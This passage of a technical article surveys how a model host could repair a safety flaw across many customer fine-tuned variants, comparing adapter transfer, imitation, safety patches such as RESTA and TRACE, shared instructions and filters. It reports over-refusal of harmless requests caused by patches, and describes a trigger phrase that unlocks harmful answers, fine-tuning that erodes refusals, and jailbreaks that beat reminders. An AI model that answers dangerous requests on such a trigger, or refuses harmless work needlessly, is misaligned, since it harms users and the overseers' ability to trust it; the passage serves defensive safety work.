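It is small mainly because every adapter is small compared with a base model. By the same reasoning, a customer could leave out the adapter, but in the paper's own experiments that would have cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 41.3% to 15.2%.

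Their accuracy results are better evidence. They updated Mistral-7B by training it further on OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, and attached adapters trained before the update. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the old adapter scored 90.2% and a newly trained one 90.7%. On the math problems, the old adapter scored higher, 41.3% against 35.0%.

Xu and colleagues got very different results when they updated Llama 3.1 8B with the same collection. Combining the update and the old adapter at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics and 52.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adjusting the weight of each raised these figures to 77.2% and 73.4%.

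Two differences may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the tasks in *PortLLM* have only two possible answers, so there are fewer ways to be wrong. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate twice as high for the base update, which probably changed the base more. Their paper also doesn't make clear whether they added these combinations to the old base or to one that already contained the update. If the base already contained it, the update was added twice, and the low figures exaggerate the harm of plain reuse.

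In another experiment, they updated Llama four times in a row, on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news articles. After each update, they attached the same MMLU adapter, which had been trained on the original base. The updated base with the adapter always did worse than the original base with it, but better than the updated base alone. The best of the four results came after the last update, when the base had been through the most training. A provider therefore can't predict how well an adapter will work just by counting the updates since the customer trained it.

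The software will not give a warning either, because an adapter normally loads without an error on any base whose matrices have the right shape. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked a random sample of 80 public adapters and found that 66% of those that would load had a mismatched base model. They also merged several adapters into Llama 3.1 8B. Math accuracy fell by 21.7 points when the set included an adapter made for Llama 3, and by 9.2 points when they left out the unsuitable adapters. They traced nearly all of the difference to the Llama 3 adapter, although some of the damage might have come from the adapter itself rather than the mismatch. A provider that changed the base under 2,000 adapters could damage hundreds of variants without seeing an error message.

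### Retraining from a better starting point

If plain reuse fails, the customer can train a new adapter on the repaired base. ReLoRA, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, makes this faster by starting from the old adapter and the base update:

starting adapter = α × (base update) + β × (old adapter)

The method first compresses the base update to the size of an adapter so that the two can be added. It then has two training steps:

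1. It searches for good values of α and β. It tries 20 pairs, measures each on 512 examples of the customer's task, and uses the results so far to choose the next pair.
2. It trains the adapter from that starting point. At first, a penalty discourages the adapter from moving far from where it began, which speeds up early progress. Later the penalty becomes ten times weaker, so the adapter can adjust more freely to the task.

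The penalty is (λ/2)(‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²), where A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices and λ sets its strength.

Averaged over six tasks, ReLoRA reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for training from scratch and 89.2% for ordinary training that started from the old adapter. These scores are close, so ReLoRA's main advantage is speed. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it reached the target accuracy 8.9 times as fast as training from scratch.

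That is the most favorable figure. Over all six tasks, the process took 5,437 minutes instead of 12,628, including the search for α and β, so it was 2.3 times as fast. The 8.9 figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's totals. It is based on a time of 255,328 seconds, or about 4,255 minutes, for training from scratch, but the paper lists only 2,791 minutes for the whole process on the same task.

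At 2.3 times the speed, retraining 2,000 adapters would take not the estimated 8,000 GPU-hours but about 3,450, or a day and a half on 100 chips. The larger obstacle remains, since both steps of ReLoRA still need examples of the customer's task.

### Translating an adapter for a different base

Other researchers have tried to convert adapters by calculation alone, with no customer data. Most of these methods begin by splitting a weight matrix into directions:

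W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are patterns that the layer detects in its input, the columns of U are patterns it can produce in its output, and Σ lists how strongly each input pattern drives its output pattern. If two base models have similar patterns, an adapter that acts on them in one model might have the same effect in the other.

*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adapter from the start, so that it can strengthen or weaken the main patterns its base model already has but can't add new ones. To move the adapter, the method projects it onto the new base's patterns and uses it only in layers where the two bases are similar enough. The customer has to train this restricted kind of adapter in advance, because the method can't move an ordinary one.

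The same group removed that restriction in ProLoRA, which works on ordinary LoRA adapters (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*). ProLoRA splits the old adapter into a part that acts along the base model's patterns and a part that acts outside them, then moves each part separately. It uses only pairs of layers that score at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

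*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) moves adapters even between unrelated model families, such as Qwen and Llama. It keeps only the strongest patterns of each base model and calculates a linear map that aligns one set with the other.

| Method | What it assumes about the two bases | Adapters it can move |
|---|---|---|
| PortLLM | They have the same architecture, and a new adapter would be almost the same as the old one | Ordinary LoRA |
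| LoRA-X | Matching layers share their main patterns, and the task only needs those patterns made stronger or weaker | Only its own kind |
| ProLoRA | Enough pairs of layers are closely related | Ordinary LoRA |
| Cross-LoRA | A linear map can line up the main patterns, even between families | Ordinary LoRA |

The tests of LoRA-X and ProLoRA mostly involve image generators. In one test, the researchers took adapters trained on Stable Diffusion XL to draw particular objects and moved them to a smaller model derived from it. The smaller model's images scored 0.352 for resemblance to the real object without an adapter and 0.539 with an adapter trained on that model. Images made with adapters moved by ProLoRA scored 0.501, but copying the old adapter into the most similar layers gave 0.475, so most of the improvement didn't require ProLoRA's extra mathematics.

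Cross-LoRA's results are weaker than its reported averages suggest. Xia and colleagues report an average gain over the base model of 0.848% for moved adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly, but the 16 individual results they list average about 0.67% for moved adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. Direct training also barely helped on many of the tests, so it was easy to match. It helped a lot on only one test, a commonsense task with Llama, where it gained 7.7% and the moved adapter gained 0.2%.

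*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes Trans-PEFT, another method that prepares adapters before an update. It hides or drops some of the base's knowledge while the customer trains the adapter, so that the adapter depends less on details that may later change. In tests on seven base models, the adapters kept their performance on updated bases without retraining. A provider could use this method for next year's adapters, but not for the existing 2,000, which are already trained.

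These conversions help an adapter fit a different base, but they don't stop it from counteracting a repair, so they would probably do little about the odd phrase. If R is a small, targeted repair, the repaired base has almost the same patterns as the old one, so converting an adapter leaves it almost unchanged. The insurer's adapter would still add about 0.5 to the harmful score.

### Negative flips

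Average accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose the insurer's old variant handled 90 of 100 test letters correctly and the new one handles 92. The update might have fixed two errors and introduced none, or fixed ten and introduced eight. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for staff who relied on the variant to handle those eight letters correctly.

A case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong is a negative flip. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied how often this happens when a developer replaces a language model's base and retrains its adapters. They use a measure from earlier work on classifiers:

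negative flip rate = (number of cases where the old model was right and the new one is wrong) / (number of cases tested)

In the example with eight broken letters, the rate is 8%. Even retraining the adapters with the same procedure on a generally better base turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

MUSCLE reduces these flips by taking the adapter trained on the new base and training it further on the customer's data. This training keeps the adapter close to the new variant on tokens it already predicts correctly, and moves it toward the old variant on the rest. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

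Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that an updated model should stay consistent with the old one when both are wrong, because people may have learned to work around the old mistakes. That makes sense if the old variant always leaves out a reference number and staff are used to adding it. It doesn't apply to the odd phrase, because the provider wants the old answer to disappear.

### Moving a variant by imitation

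When a base model's architecture changes, the old adapter may be impossible to load. Chen and colleagues studied such upgrades on phones. Much of what an adapter modified in Qwen3-1.7B no longer exists in Qwen3.5-2B. The number of layers drops from 28 to 24, the vocabulary grows from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, and three quarters of the new model's attention layers (which relate the words in a text to each other) are of a different type.

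The phone could use the vendor's generic adapter for the new base, but that caused the 15.4-point drop in film-tagging accuracy described earlier, and drops of 12.1 and 13.7 points on two other upgrades. The phone could also retrain, but only if it had kept a record of every tag its owner had chosen.

The researchers also tested a smaller update, which they call a refresh, that changed the weights of Qwen3-4B but kept its architecture. The old personal adapters loaded normally, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, 18 of the 19 people were worse off, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. (This rate leaves out answers that were already wrong, so it is somewhat higher than the rate in *MUSCLE* would be.) This test is the closest of theirs to the provider's situation, although a refresh changes a model much more than a repair aimed at one phrase.

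Heirloom, the system they propose, gives up on moving the weights and has a new adapter imitate the old variant. For film tagging, it works like this:

1. The phone collects up to 128 film descriptions that its owner has tagged before. It doesn't need the tags.
2. The old variant reads each description and gives a probability for each of 15 possible tags. The phone stores these probabilities, which take up about 4 kilobytes.
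3. The phone removes the old base from memory and loads the new one.
4. Starting from the vendor's adapter, it trains a new personal adapter until the new variant's probabilities are close to the stored ones.
5. It replaces the old adapter and deletes the stored probabilities.

The training in step 4 minimizes this quantity, averaged over the films:

KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over the 15 tags and is zero when the two variants give identical probabilities, growing as they diverge. Using all 15 probabilities preserves more than using only the top tag, because the new adapter also learns which tags the old variant nearly chose. Training on the top tag alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

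The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with each person's variant before the update.

| Method | Qwen 2B upgrade | Qwen 4B upgrade | Phi upgrade | Qwen 4B refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's adapter | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 | −14.3 |
| Copied personal adapter | Not possible | Not possible | Not tested in full | −7.2 |
| Retraining with the owner's tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
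| Imitation, stored descriptions | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Imitation, descriptions written by the new base | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −3.2 |

Imitation with stored descriptions also caused fewer negative flips than retraining on three of the four updates, and the same number on the fourth. When the researchers used the old base with the vendor's adapter as the model to imitate, instead of the old personal variant, accuracy fell by 10.6 to 15.0 points on the three upgrades. The benefit therefore came from the old personal variant and not from the training procedure.

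The insurer's variant writes letters, which is more like another task they tested, writing headlines in the style of a particular journalist. The old variant wrote headlines for up to 512 stored articles, and the new variant was trained on those headlines. This mostly preserved similarity to the journalist's own headlines, with scores going from 12.7 to 12.3 on one upgrade and from 13.4 to 13.6 on the other. Retraining on the journalist's real headlines improved on the old variant, with scores of 13.1 and 14.6.

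On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving one film-tagging variant to the new 4B model by imitation took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining used 5.3%, mainly because it needed two passes through the data instead of eight. When the phone had no stored descriptions, it had to train on 512 substitutes, which took more than two hours and an estimated 60% to 69% of the battery, an acceptable amount if the phone is charging overnight.

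The order of the steps matters on a phone because memory is limited. While the new 4B model was training, only 2.2 gigabytes remained free, too little for the old base, which needed 3.9. A provider's servers wouldn't have this problem.

The last row of the table may be the most useful to a provider. It suggests that a provider could move a variant without any of the customer's data, with a loss of one to three points on a task like film tagging. To do this, the provider would have to keep the flawed base running internally until every old variant had answered its prompts, even if customers could no longer use that base.

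### Apple's adapters

Apple made app developers responsible for moving their adapters to new versions of its model, and later stopped supporting adapters. Its operating systems include a language model that apps can use, and developers could train their own adapters for it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matched a specific version of the system model. To support people on different versions of the operating system, a developer had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version.

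Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, so Apple advised developers to keep them on a server and let each device download the compatible one. It also warned developers about the work of retraining adapters for system updates, and suggested trying better prompts first or letting the model call outside tools. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's model between mid-2025 and June 2026.

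Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit was the last, and it doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. A developer whose apps used custom adapters asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, whether there would be a new version. The reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", with no reason given.

Apple's original rule required developers to train a new adapter for every new version of the base model. This avoided the risk of running an old adapter on a base it didn't fit, but developers had to repeat their work each time. Without adapters, one update can correct the system model for every app that uses it, but an app that depended on its adapter now has to rely on prompts and tools.

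### Does the repair survive?

For all the methods of moving adapters, developers measure only whether the variant still does the customer's task, such as sorting posts, tagging films or drawing in the right style. These results are weak evidence about repairs, because a moved variant could pass every test and still answer dangerous requests that contain the odd phrase.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ReLoRA only on updates made by further pre-training. They expect it would also work after the kinds of training that developers use to make models safer, but they have not tested this.

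*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) comes a little closer. The researchers took alignment-trained versions of Llama 3.1, subtracted the original Llama 3.1 weights, and added the difference to the older Llama 3.0. This is much like adding R to a neighboring model, and the improvements carried over. But the tests covered math, knowledge and following instructions, not whether refusals carried over.

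The closest measurements come from research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model without retraining all of it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several base models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions, and checked which edits still worked. In the worst LoRA result they highlight, the share of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 that worked fell from 93.2% before fine-tuning to 50.5% afterward.

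Other edits survived LoRA training well. In a less demanding test on a different model, the same editing method and number of edits had a success rate of 98.4% before training and 99.7% after. Survival also depended on the editing method. When the researchers made 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training reduced the success rate by 35 points for one method and 10 points for another. A provider could therefore choose a repair method partly for how well its edits survive fine-tuning, but would have to test that on its own model.

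Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that models lose edited facts during fine-tuning much more readily than facts from pre-training. They report that freezing the edited layers helps considerably. This suggests that the provider could repair a few layers and forbid customers' adapters from changing them. But Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers without edits erased more edits than training all of them. The provider shouldn't rely on freezing the repaired layers until someone explains the disagreement.

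In both studies, the edit came before the fine-tuning, as it does when a customer trains a new adapter on a repaired base, W + R + Δᵢ′. The provider plans instead to reuse an adapter trained before the repair, W + R + Δᵢ. The old adapter could be safer, because its training could not have counteracted R, or more dangerous, because it may contain corrections for a flaw that is no longer there, as in the deadline example. Facts also differ from refusals. The studies are good evidence that a repair to the base can wear off in a variant, but they don't show how often that would happen with the odd phrase.

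Adjusting an adapter to suit the customer's task could weaken a repair. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues got the best starting points by multiplying the old adapter by 1.4 to 1.9. For example, if the repaired base has a harmful score of −0.20 and the adapter adds 0.15, the score is −0.05 and the variant refuses. Multiplying the adapter by 1.8 makes it add 0.27, which raises the score to 0.07, and the variant answers.

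The weight on the base update could matter more. The best value in the early MMLU experiment was 0.3. If the update were the repair and the variant received only 0.3 of it, the harmful score would fall from 1.0 to 0.64, still far from a refusal. A provider should therefore install the whole repair in the base and search only for settings that keep it intact. It could add dangerous requests to the 512 examples and reject any setting under which the model answers them.

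The provider can use the negative flip rate to measure directly whether the repair survived the move. It would count the dangerous requests that the repaired base refuses and the moved variant answers. With 100 such requests per variant, the whole fleet would need 200,000 answers, which takes about 33 minutes at one second each and 100 at a time. Since the test is so quick, the provider has no good reason to assume that the repair survived instead of running it.

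### Does imitation carry over the flaw?

Heirloom trains a new adapter to behave like the old, flawed variant. If the insurer's variant has learned to reject valid claims, a successful imitation will reject them too. Chen and colleagues found that imitation tends to preserve the old variant's wrong decisions along with its right ones, and that retraining on the owner's real choices corrects more of the mistakes.

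The odd phrase is a different case, because ordinary claims letters don't contain it. The new adapter trains on how the old variant answers those letters, and never sees how it answers the phrase. The calculation used earlier for subliminal learning gives a rough idea of what happens next. Suppose the repaired base, W + R, starts to imitate the old variant, W + Δ. Let J again describe how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, counting only outputs on the letters used for imitation. For small changes, a training step of size η moves the weights by about:

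ηJᵀJ(Δ − R)

The difference Δ − R appears because going from the repaired base to the old variant means adding the adapter and removing the repair. To see what the step does to the repair, multiply it by R:

η[(JR) · (JΔ) − |JR|²]

JR is the repair's effect on answers to ordinary letters. If the repair changes only how the model responds to the phrase, JR is close to zero, so the whole expression is too, and imitation leaves the repair intact. If the repair also changes answers to ordinary letters, perhaps by making the model more cautious in general, the second term is negative, and imitation starts to undo the repair unless the adapter pushes ordinary answers in the same direction as the repair.

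A narrow repair should therefore survive imitation better than a broad one. But the calculation covers only small steps, and training a real adapter takes many. The new adapter could also accidentally raise the harmful score, as the insurer's old one did in the first example.

The provider also has to check the prompts it uses. If the stored inputs include a message to the insurer that contains the odd phrase, the old variant will give its dangerous answer and the new one will learn from it. Now that the provider knows the phrase, it can prevent this by removing every input that contains it.

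A more general precaution would be to train the new adapter on answers from two teacher models. The old variant would answer the claims letters, and the repaired base would answer a set of dangerous requests, some with the phrase and some without. MUSCLE already switches between two models during training, but its rule favors the old variant wherever the new adapter makes a mistake. On dangerous requests, the new adapter would always need to learn from the repaired base instead.

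## Repairing many variants with one shared patch or filter

An old adapter can counteract a repair to the base, and a merged or fully fine-tuned variant has no separate adapter to attach to a repaired base. Another kind of repair leaves every variant where it is and adds the same correction to all of them:

deployed model = W + Δᵢ + λP

As before, W is the old base and Δᵢ is customer i's change. P is a safety patch, a weight change that the provider prepares once for that base, and the number λ sets how strongly to apply the patch.

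For separate adapters on a shared server, applying a safety patch involves the same arithmetic as a base repair, but engineers design the patch to work on the variants, including those with weakened refusals, rather than to fix the base. The patch also works on merged and fully fine-tuned variants, as long as the provider can edit their weights. If it causes trouble, the provider can remove it from the whole fleet.

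### One strength for every variant

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, made an early patch of this kind, called RESTA. They wanted the weight change that separates a safe model from an unsafe one. Comparing a finished chat model with an earlier version wouldn't isolate it, because the training in between also makes the model more helpful. So they made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, and subtracted:

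P = W − W_unsafe

To see why adding P should help, suppose that a customer's training taught the model a task, Tᵢ, and also removed some amount cᵢ of its safety. Then Δᵢ = Tᵢ − cᵢP, and the patched variant is:

W + Δᵢ + λP = W + Tᵢ + (λ − cᵢ)P

If λ equals cᵢ, the patch cancels the damage without affecting the task. But the provider uses the same λ for every customer, and cᵢ varies. If λ is 0.5, a variant with a cᵢ of 1.5 is still 1.0 short of the base, while a variant with a cᵢ of 0 ends up 0.5 past it and may start refusing harmless requests. Real weight changes don't split this neatly into damage and task, but both problems occur in experiments.

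Bhardwaj and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and patched five LoRA variants of Llama-2, three trained on instructions in different languages, one on code and one on math. On 550 harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 33.6% to 13.2%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. After patching, the Hindi variant gave 6.2% unsafe answers and the code variant 20.9%, so the patch was much too weak for the code variant. The patch worked better on fully fine-tuned variants, where the average fell from 22.2% to 4.7%. The patch was made using 100 of the 550 test questions, but unsafe answers from the LoRA variants also fell by about two thirds on three other sets of questions. The patch reduced the LoRA variants' task performance by about 2.4%.

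Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, found the opposite problem when they applied a version of RESTA to a Llama-2 chat model that no customer had fine-tuned. The model's refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming words in them, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a process, rose from 8% to 66%. The success rate of four attack methods for tricking the model into harmful answers also rose, from 24% to 40%.

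Zhao and colleagues avoided this by combining two patches, one against harmful answers and one against needless refusals, and limiting their overlap in the weights that matter most to each. Needless refusals fell to 3.3% and successful attacks to about 7%. They tested this on four original chat models, not on a large set of variants.

A single λ may not suit every variant. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested RESTA on two variants of the same base model, one that a malicious customer had trained on harmful answers and one that an honest customer had trained to summarize conversations. Raising λ increased the first variant's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but reduced the second variant's summarization score from 50.4% to 6.3%. Even then, about a quarter of the first variant's answers were still unsafe.

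### Training a patch on simulated customers

TRACE, which has nothing to do with the lineage method of the same name, doesn't search for a better λ. It keeps λ at 1 and trains a better patch, as follows:

1. The provider starts with its safe base model and an empty patch, which is a LoRA adapter of rank 64.
2. It switches the patch off and trains the model for one step on a few harmful examples and a few ordinary ones. This imitates a customer whose data damages the model.
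3. It freezes the damaged model, switches the patch on, and trains only the patch for one step. The patched model should now refuse the harmful requests and still answer the ordinary ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 through ten passes over the data. The model becomes more and more damaged, and the patch has to work at every stage.
5. It throws the damaged model away and keeps the patch, which it then adds to every variant of that base.

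The provider doesn't need customer data for this. Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples from public collections and paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence apology.

In the earlier example, a repair that lowered the harmful score by 1.2 fixed the base, which scored 1.0, but not the insurer's variant, which scored 1.5. A simulation like TRACE's might raise the score from 1.0 to 2.0 during training, so the patch would have to lower it by more than 2.0. That is enough to fix the insurer's variant too, and the ordinary examples discourage the patch from doing the same to harmless requests.

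Li and colleagues tested whether the simulation was necessary by leaving parts of it out. Without any patch, the damaged variants gave safe answers to 9.6% of harmful requests. A patch trained only on the undamaged base raised this to 16.0%, one trained only on the most damaged model gave 9.0%, and the full method reached 100%. So a correction that works on the base can be nearly useless on variants that have drifted far from it. When the researchers removed the ordinary examples from either step, the patched model only repeated the same few tokens.

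The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Simulated customers fully fine-tuned these models for five epochs on harmful examples, on an ordinary task, or on both. The ordinary tasks were summarizing conversations, writing database queries and solving math problems. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests in some tests. For comparison, it includes Safe Delta, which suppresses parts of the customer's change that seem to reduce safety, and the method from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which gives each variant a little extra training on a single safety example.

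| Base and customer's data | No repair | RESTA | Safe Delta | Safety at One Shot | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 harmful examples | 18% | 99% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, 500 harmful examples | 10% | 15% | 12% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama, 1,000 harmful examples | 11% | 8% | 15% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama, math and 500 harmful examples | 12% | 21% | 98% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, 1,000 harmful examples | 2% | 3% | 21% | 2% | 100% |
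| Qwen, database queries and 500 harmful examples | 4% | 4% | 100% | 7% | 94% |

TRACE reached a safety rate of 100% in all six tests with purely harmful data and between 94% and 100% in the six with mixed data. Safe Delta was slightly safer in two of the mixed tests, but it cut the accuracy of Llama's mixed math variant from 40% to 2%. TRACE's patch kept task accuracy within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched variant's in all twelve measurements. When simulated customers trained for up to 30 epochs, the lowest safety rate was 98.7%.

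Training the patch for Llama took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a variant took 0.41 seconds, not counting the time to load and save files. The provider could patch 2,000 full-sized variants in about 14 minutes. The extra training in *Safety at One Shot* takes 15 seconds per variant, so 2,000 variants would take over eight hours, which is still manageable. TRACE's main advantage over that method is its reliability.

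These results are excellent, but they come from variants unlike the insurer's. Li and colleagues measured safety in variants trained at least partly on harmful data, where the damage is severe. For variants trained only on ordinary data, they reported accuracy but not safety. They tested clearly harmful requests and left borderline cases for later work. The insurer's fraud team may need to ask how people stage car accidents. A patch that teaches one fixed apology could easily make the variant refuse that question, and neither the safety tests nor the three ordinary tasks would reveal the problem.

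### From weight differences to safety directions

Another group of patches is based on the model's internal signals, the lists of numbers its layers produce. Engineers average these lists over safe answers and over unsafe ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in which the signals differ. Pushing a variant's signals toward the safe side should make it refuse more often.

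In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built SafetyLock on this idea. Finding such directions in the original model took two to ten minutes, and reusing them took less than 0.01 seconds per variant. They tested it on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used. For a Llama-3-8B variant trained on ordinary instructions, the harmfulness rate fell from 54.2% to a reported 0.03%, which is hard to explain with 330 answers, since a single harmful one would be 0.3%. For a Mistral variant with 123 billion weights, the rate fell from 49.1% to 5.2%. The patched Llama variant answered 98.1% of ordinary requests normally, compared with 99.4% before the patch.

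Reusing the directions makes sense only if fine-tuning leaves them mostly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that it did, but they looked closely at just one part of one model, and they trained the variants themselves, whereas a provider's customers choose their own data and settings. Han and Takahashi came closer to that situation by testing patches on models that other people had published on Hugging Face.

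### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi began by measuring what fine-tuning had done to these models. They chose 14 models from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, including the developers' own instruction-tuned versions for comparison. They preferred models with good documentation, so the results don't represent Hugging Face as a whole. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 on four measures:

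- refusing harmful requests
- refusing to help with cyberattacks
- answering harmless requests that look suspicious
- general knowledge and reasoning

The overall score is the average of the four. On the Llama panel, changes from the instruction-tuned model ranged from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 15.5. The model that lost 15.5 points was the pretrained one that Meta's instruction-tuned version came from, so no customer's training caused that loss. The largest loss among the fine-tunes was 14.3 points. The average loss was 4.2 points for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen.

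Llama variants lost 9.5 points on general ability and just under 5 on each kind of harmful request. Qwen variants refused harmful requests about as often as before, but they lost 20.1 points on harmless requests because they refused many more of them. A patch that strengthens refusals doesn't address the Qwen variants' main problem and might make it worse.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

The patch that Han and Takahashi propose, the Safety Direction Adapter, turns a safety direction into a weight change. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the instruction-tuned model, subtract the average signals, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. For each weight matrix W that they patch, the change is:

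λP = λv(vᵀW)

For an input x, the patch adds λv(vᵀWx) to the layer's output. This is the part of the base's output that already points along v, multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.2, a signal of 5 along v becomes 6, and signals perpendicular to v stay the same. In the main version, each layer has its own v.

The change has rank 1, so the patch stores only two lists of numbers for each matrix it changes. Standard adapter software can load and remove the patch. Once the prompts were ready, finding the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on an older GPU, and the same file then served every variant in the family.

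The table shows the average effect of the main version, in points. Higher is better in every column, so a negative number under "harmless requests" means more needless refusals.

| Base family | Average lost in fine-tuning | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability | Average gained from patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 4.2 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
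| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 7.7 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.0 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 3.6 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

On the small models, the patch offset about 55% of the average loss for Llama and 36% for Qwen, but it didn't repair the largest losses from fine-tuning. The small Llama variants had lost most on general ability, and the patch restored none of it. The small Qwen variants had lost most on harmless requests, and the patch lowered that score by another 1.9 points. The averages rose because the patched models refused harmful requests more often, in some cases more often than the original. A worried provider may want those extra refusals.

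Results were worse on the larger models, which are closer to what a provider would offer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama variants recovered only about 10% of their average loss. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen variants became safer, but they refused so many more harmless requests that their average fell.

The patch also harmed some variants, which the averages obscure. Three of the eight small Llama models lost 1.1 to 2.0 points overall after patching. Two of them, CyberXP_Agent and Vikhr-Instruct, were the only models whose scores had risen during fine-tuning, and the third had lost less than any of the rest. The formula predicts this pattern when λ is larger than cᵢ, since these variants had the least damage to repair.

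Han and Takahashi ran RESTA and SafetyLock on the same eight models. RESTA raised the average score by 2.3 points, the same as their own patch. It improved scores on harmful requests by less (5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the patch), but it slightly reduced needless refusals. SafetyLock also made the models safer, but it lowered scores by 13.8 points on harmless requests and 6.2 on general ability, so the average fell by 2.4. These results are far worse than the near-perfect ones in SafetyLock's own paper, although the models here were much smaller.

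The assumption behind SafetyLock was also less well supported. The similarity between the refusal direction in a Llama variant and the one in its base ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. But one variant with low similarity gained 6.5 points from the Safety Direction Adapter, while another with similarity near 1 gained almost nothing, so the provider can't use similarity to decide which variants to patch.

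Whether the patch helps can depend on the prompts used to find v. The harmless prompts in the main version included questions from the tests of general ability and needless refusal, so subtracting their average may have made the models less likely to answer such questions. When the researchers used ordinary instructions instead, the patch's effect on Vikhr-Instruct went from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. They tried this on only two models, but the result suggests a better patch of the same kind is possible.

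All of these differences are small compared with the disagreement between the three AI models that judged the answers. All three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge's scores instead of the majority's sometimes changed the measured effect on harmful requests from positive to negative. The broad pattern of more refusals of every kind is believable, but the difference between 2.3 and 2.8 points means very little.

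### Instructions shared by all variants

A provider can also change the model's inputs or outputs instead of its weights. The simplest correction is an instruction that the provider's software adds to every conversation, such as a reminder to refuse dangerous requests. The instruction applies to all hosted variants as soon as the provider saves it, and it is just as easy to remove.

The reminder is convenient but gives limited protection. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it cut the share of harmful requests that a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B answered from 42.9% to 19.8%, while SafetyLock cut it to 0.2%. An attack method called DeepInception succeeded 98% of the time with or without the reminder. Han and Takahashi instructed every model in their audit to refuse unsafe requests, so the losses they found occurred despite that instruction.

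A trained instruction can work better than a written one in the same place in the prompt. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 artificial tokens in front of each request. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word, and training adjusts those numbers to change how the model answers. The researchers first trained the tokens to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it favor those answers over the old model's. For Llama-2-7B, the tokens amount to 0.003% of the model's size. They reduced toxic text substantially, while a written request for safe responses barely helped.

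Arif and colleagues describe a vendor that sends such a prefix to its customers between major releases. That would suit a provider with 2,000 variants, but Arif and colleagues tested the prefixes on released models, not on customers' versions. The insurer's adapter might change how the model responds to the artificial tokens, for the same reasons it might counteract a repair to the weights.

### Filters on requests and answers

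A filter avoids that uncertainty because it is a separate program that fine-tuning a variant doesn't change. It checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The provider can repair the filter once and use the repaired version with every variant.

Microsoft runs a filter alongside the models on its Foundry platform. It uses several classifiers to look for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each at four levels of severity. Amazon sells a service called Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* lists fine-tuned models among those it can cover. Since April 2026, a company's security team has been able to enforce one filter on every request that any of the company's accounts sends to a Bedrock model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). The customer controls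 this filter, so the insurer could use it to cover all of its own variants but not the bakery's. To cover both, the hosting company would have to impose its own filter.

Central control also means that one mistake can affect many models at once. The programming news site daily.dev warns in its summary of Amazon's announcement that an incorrect filter identifier can block access to models entirely.

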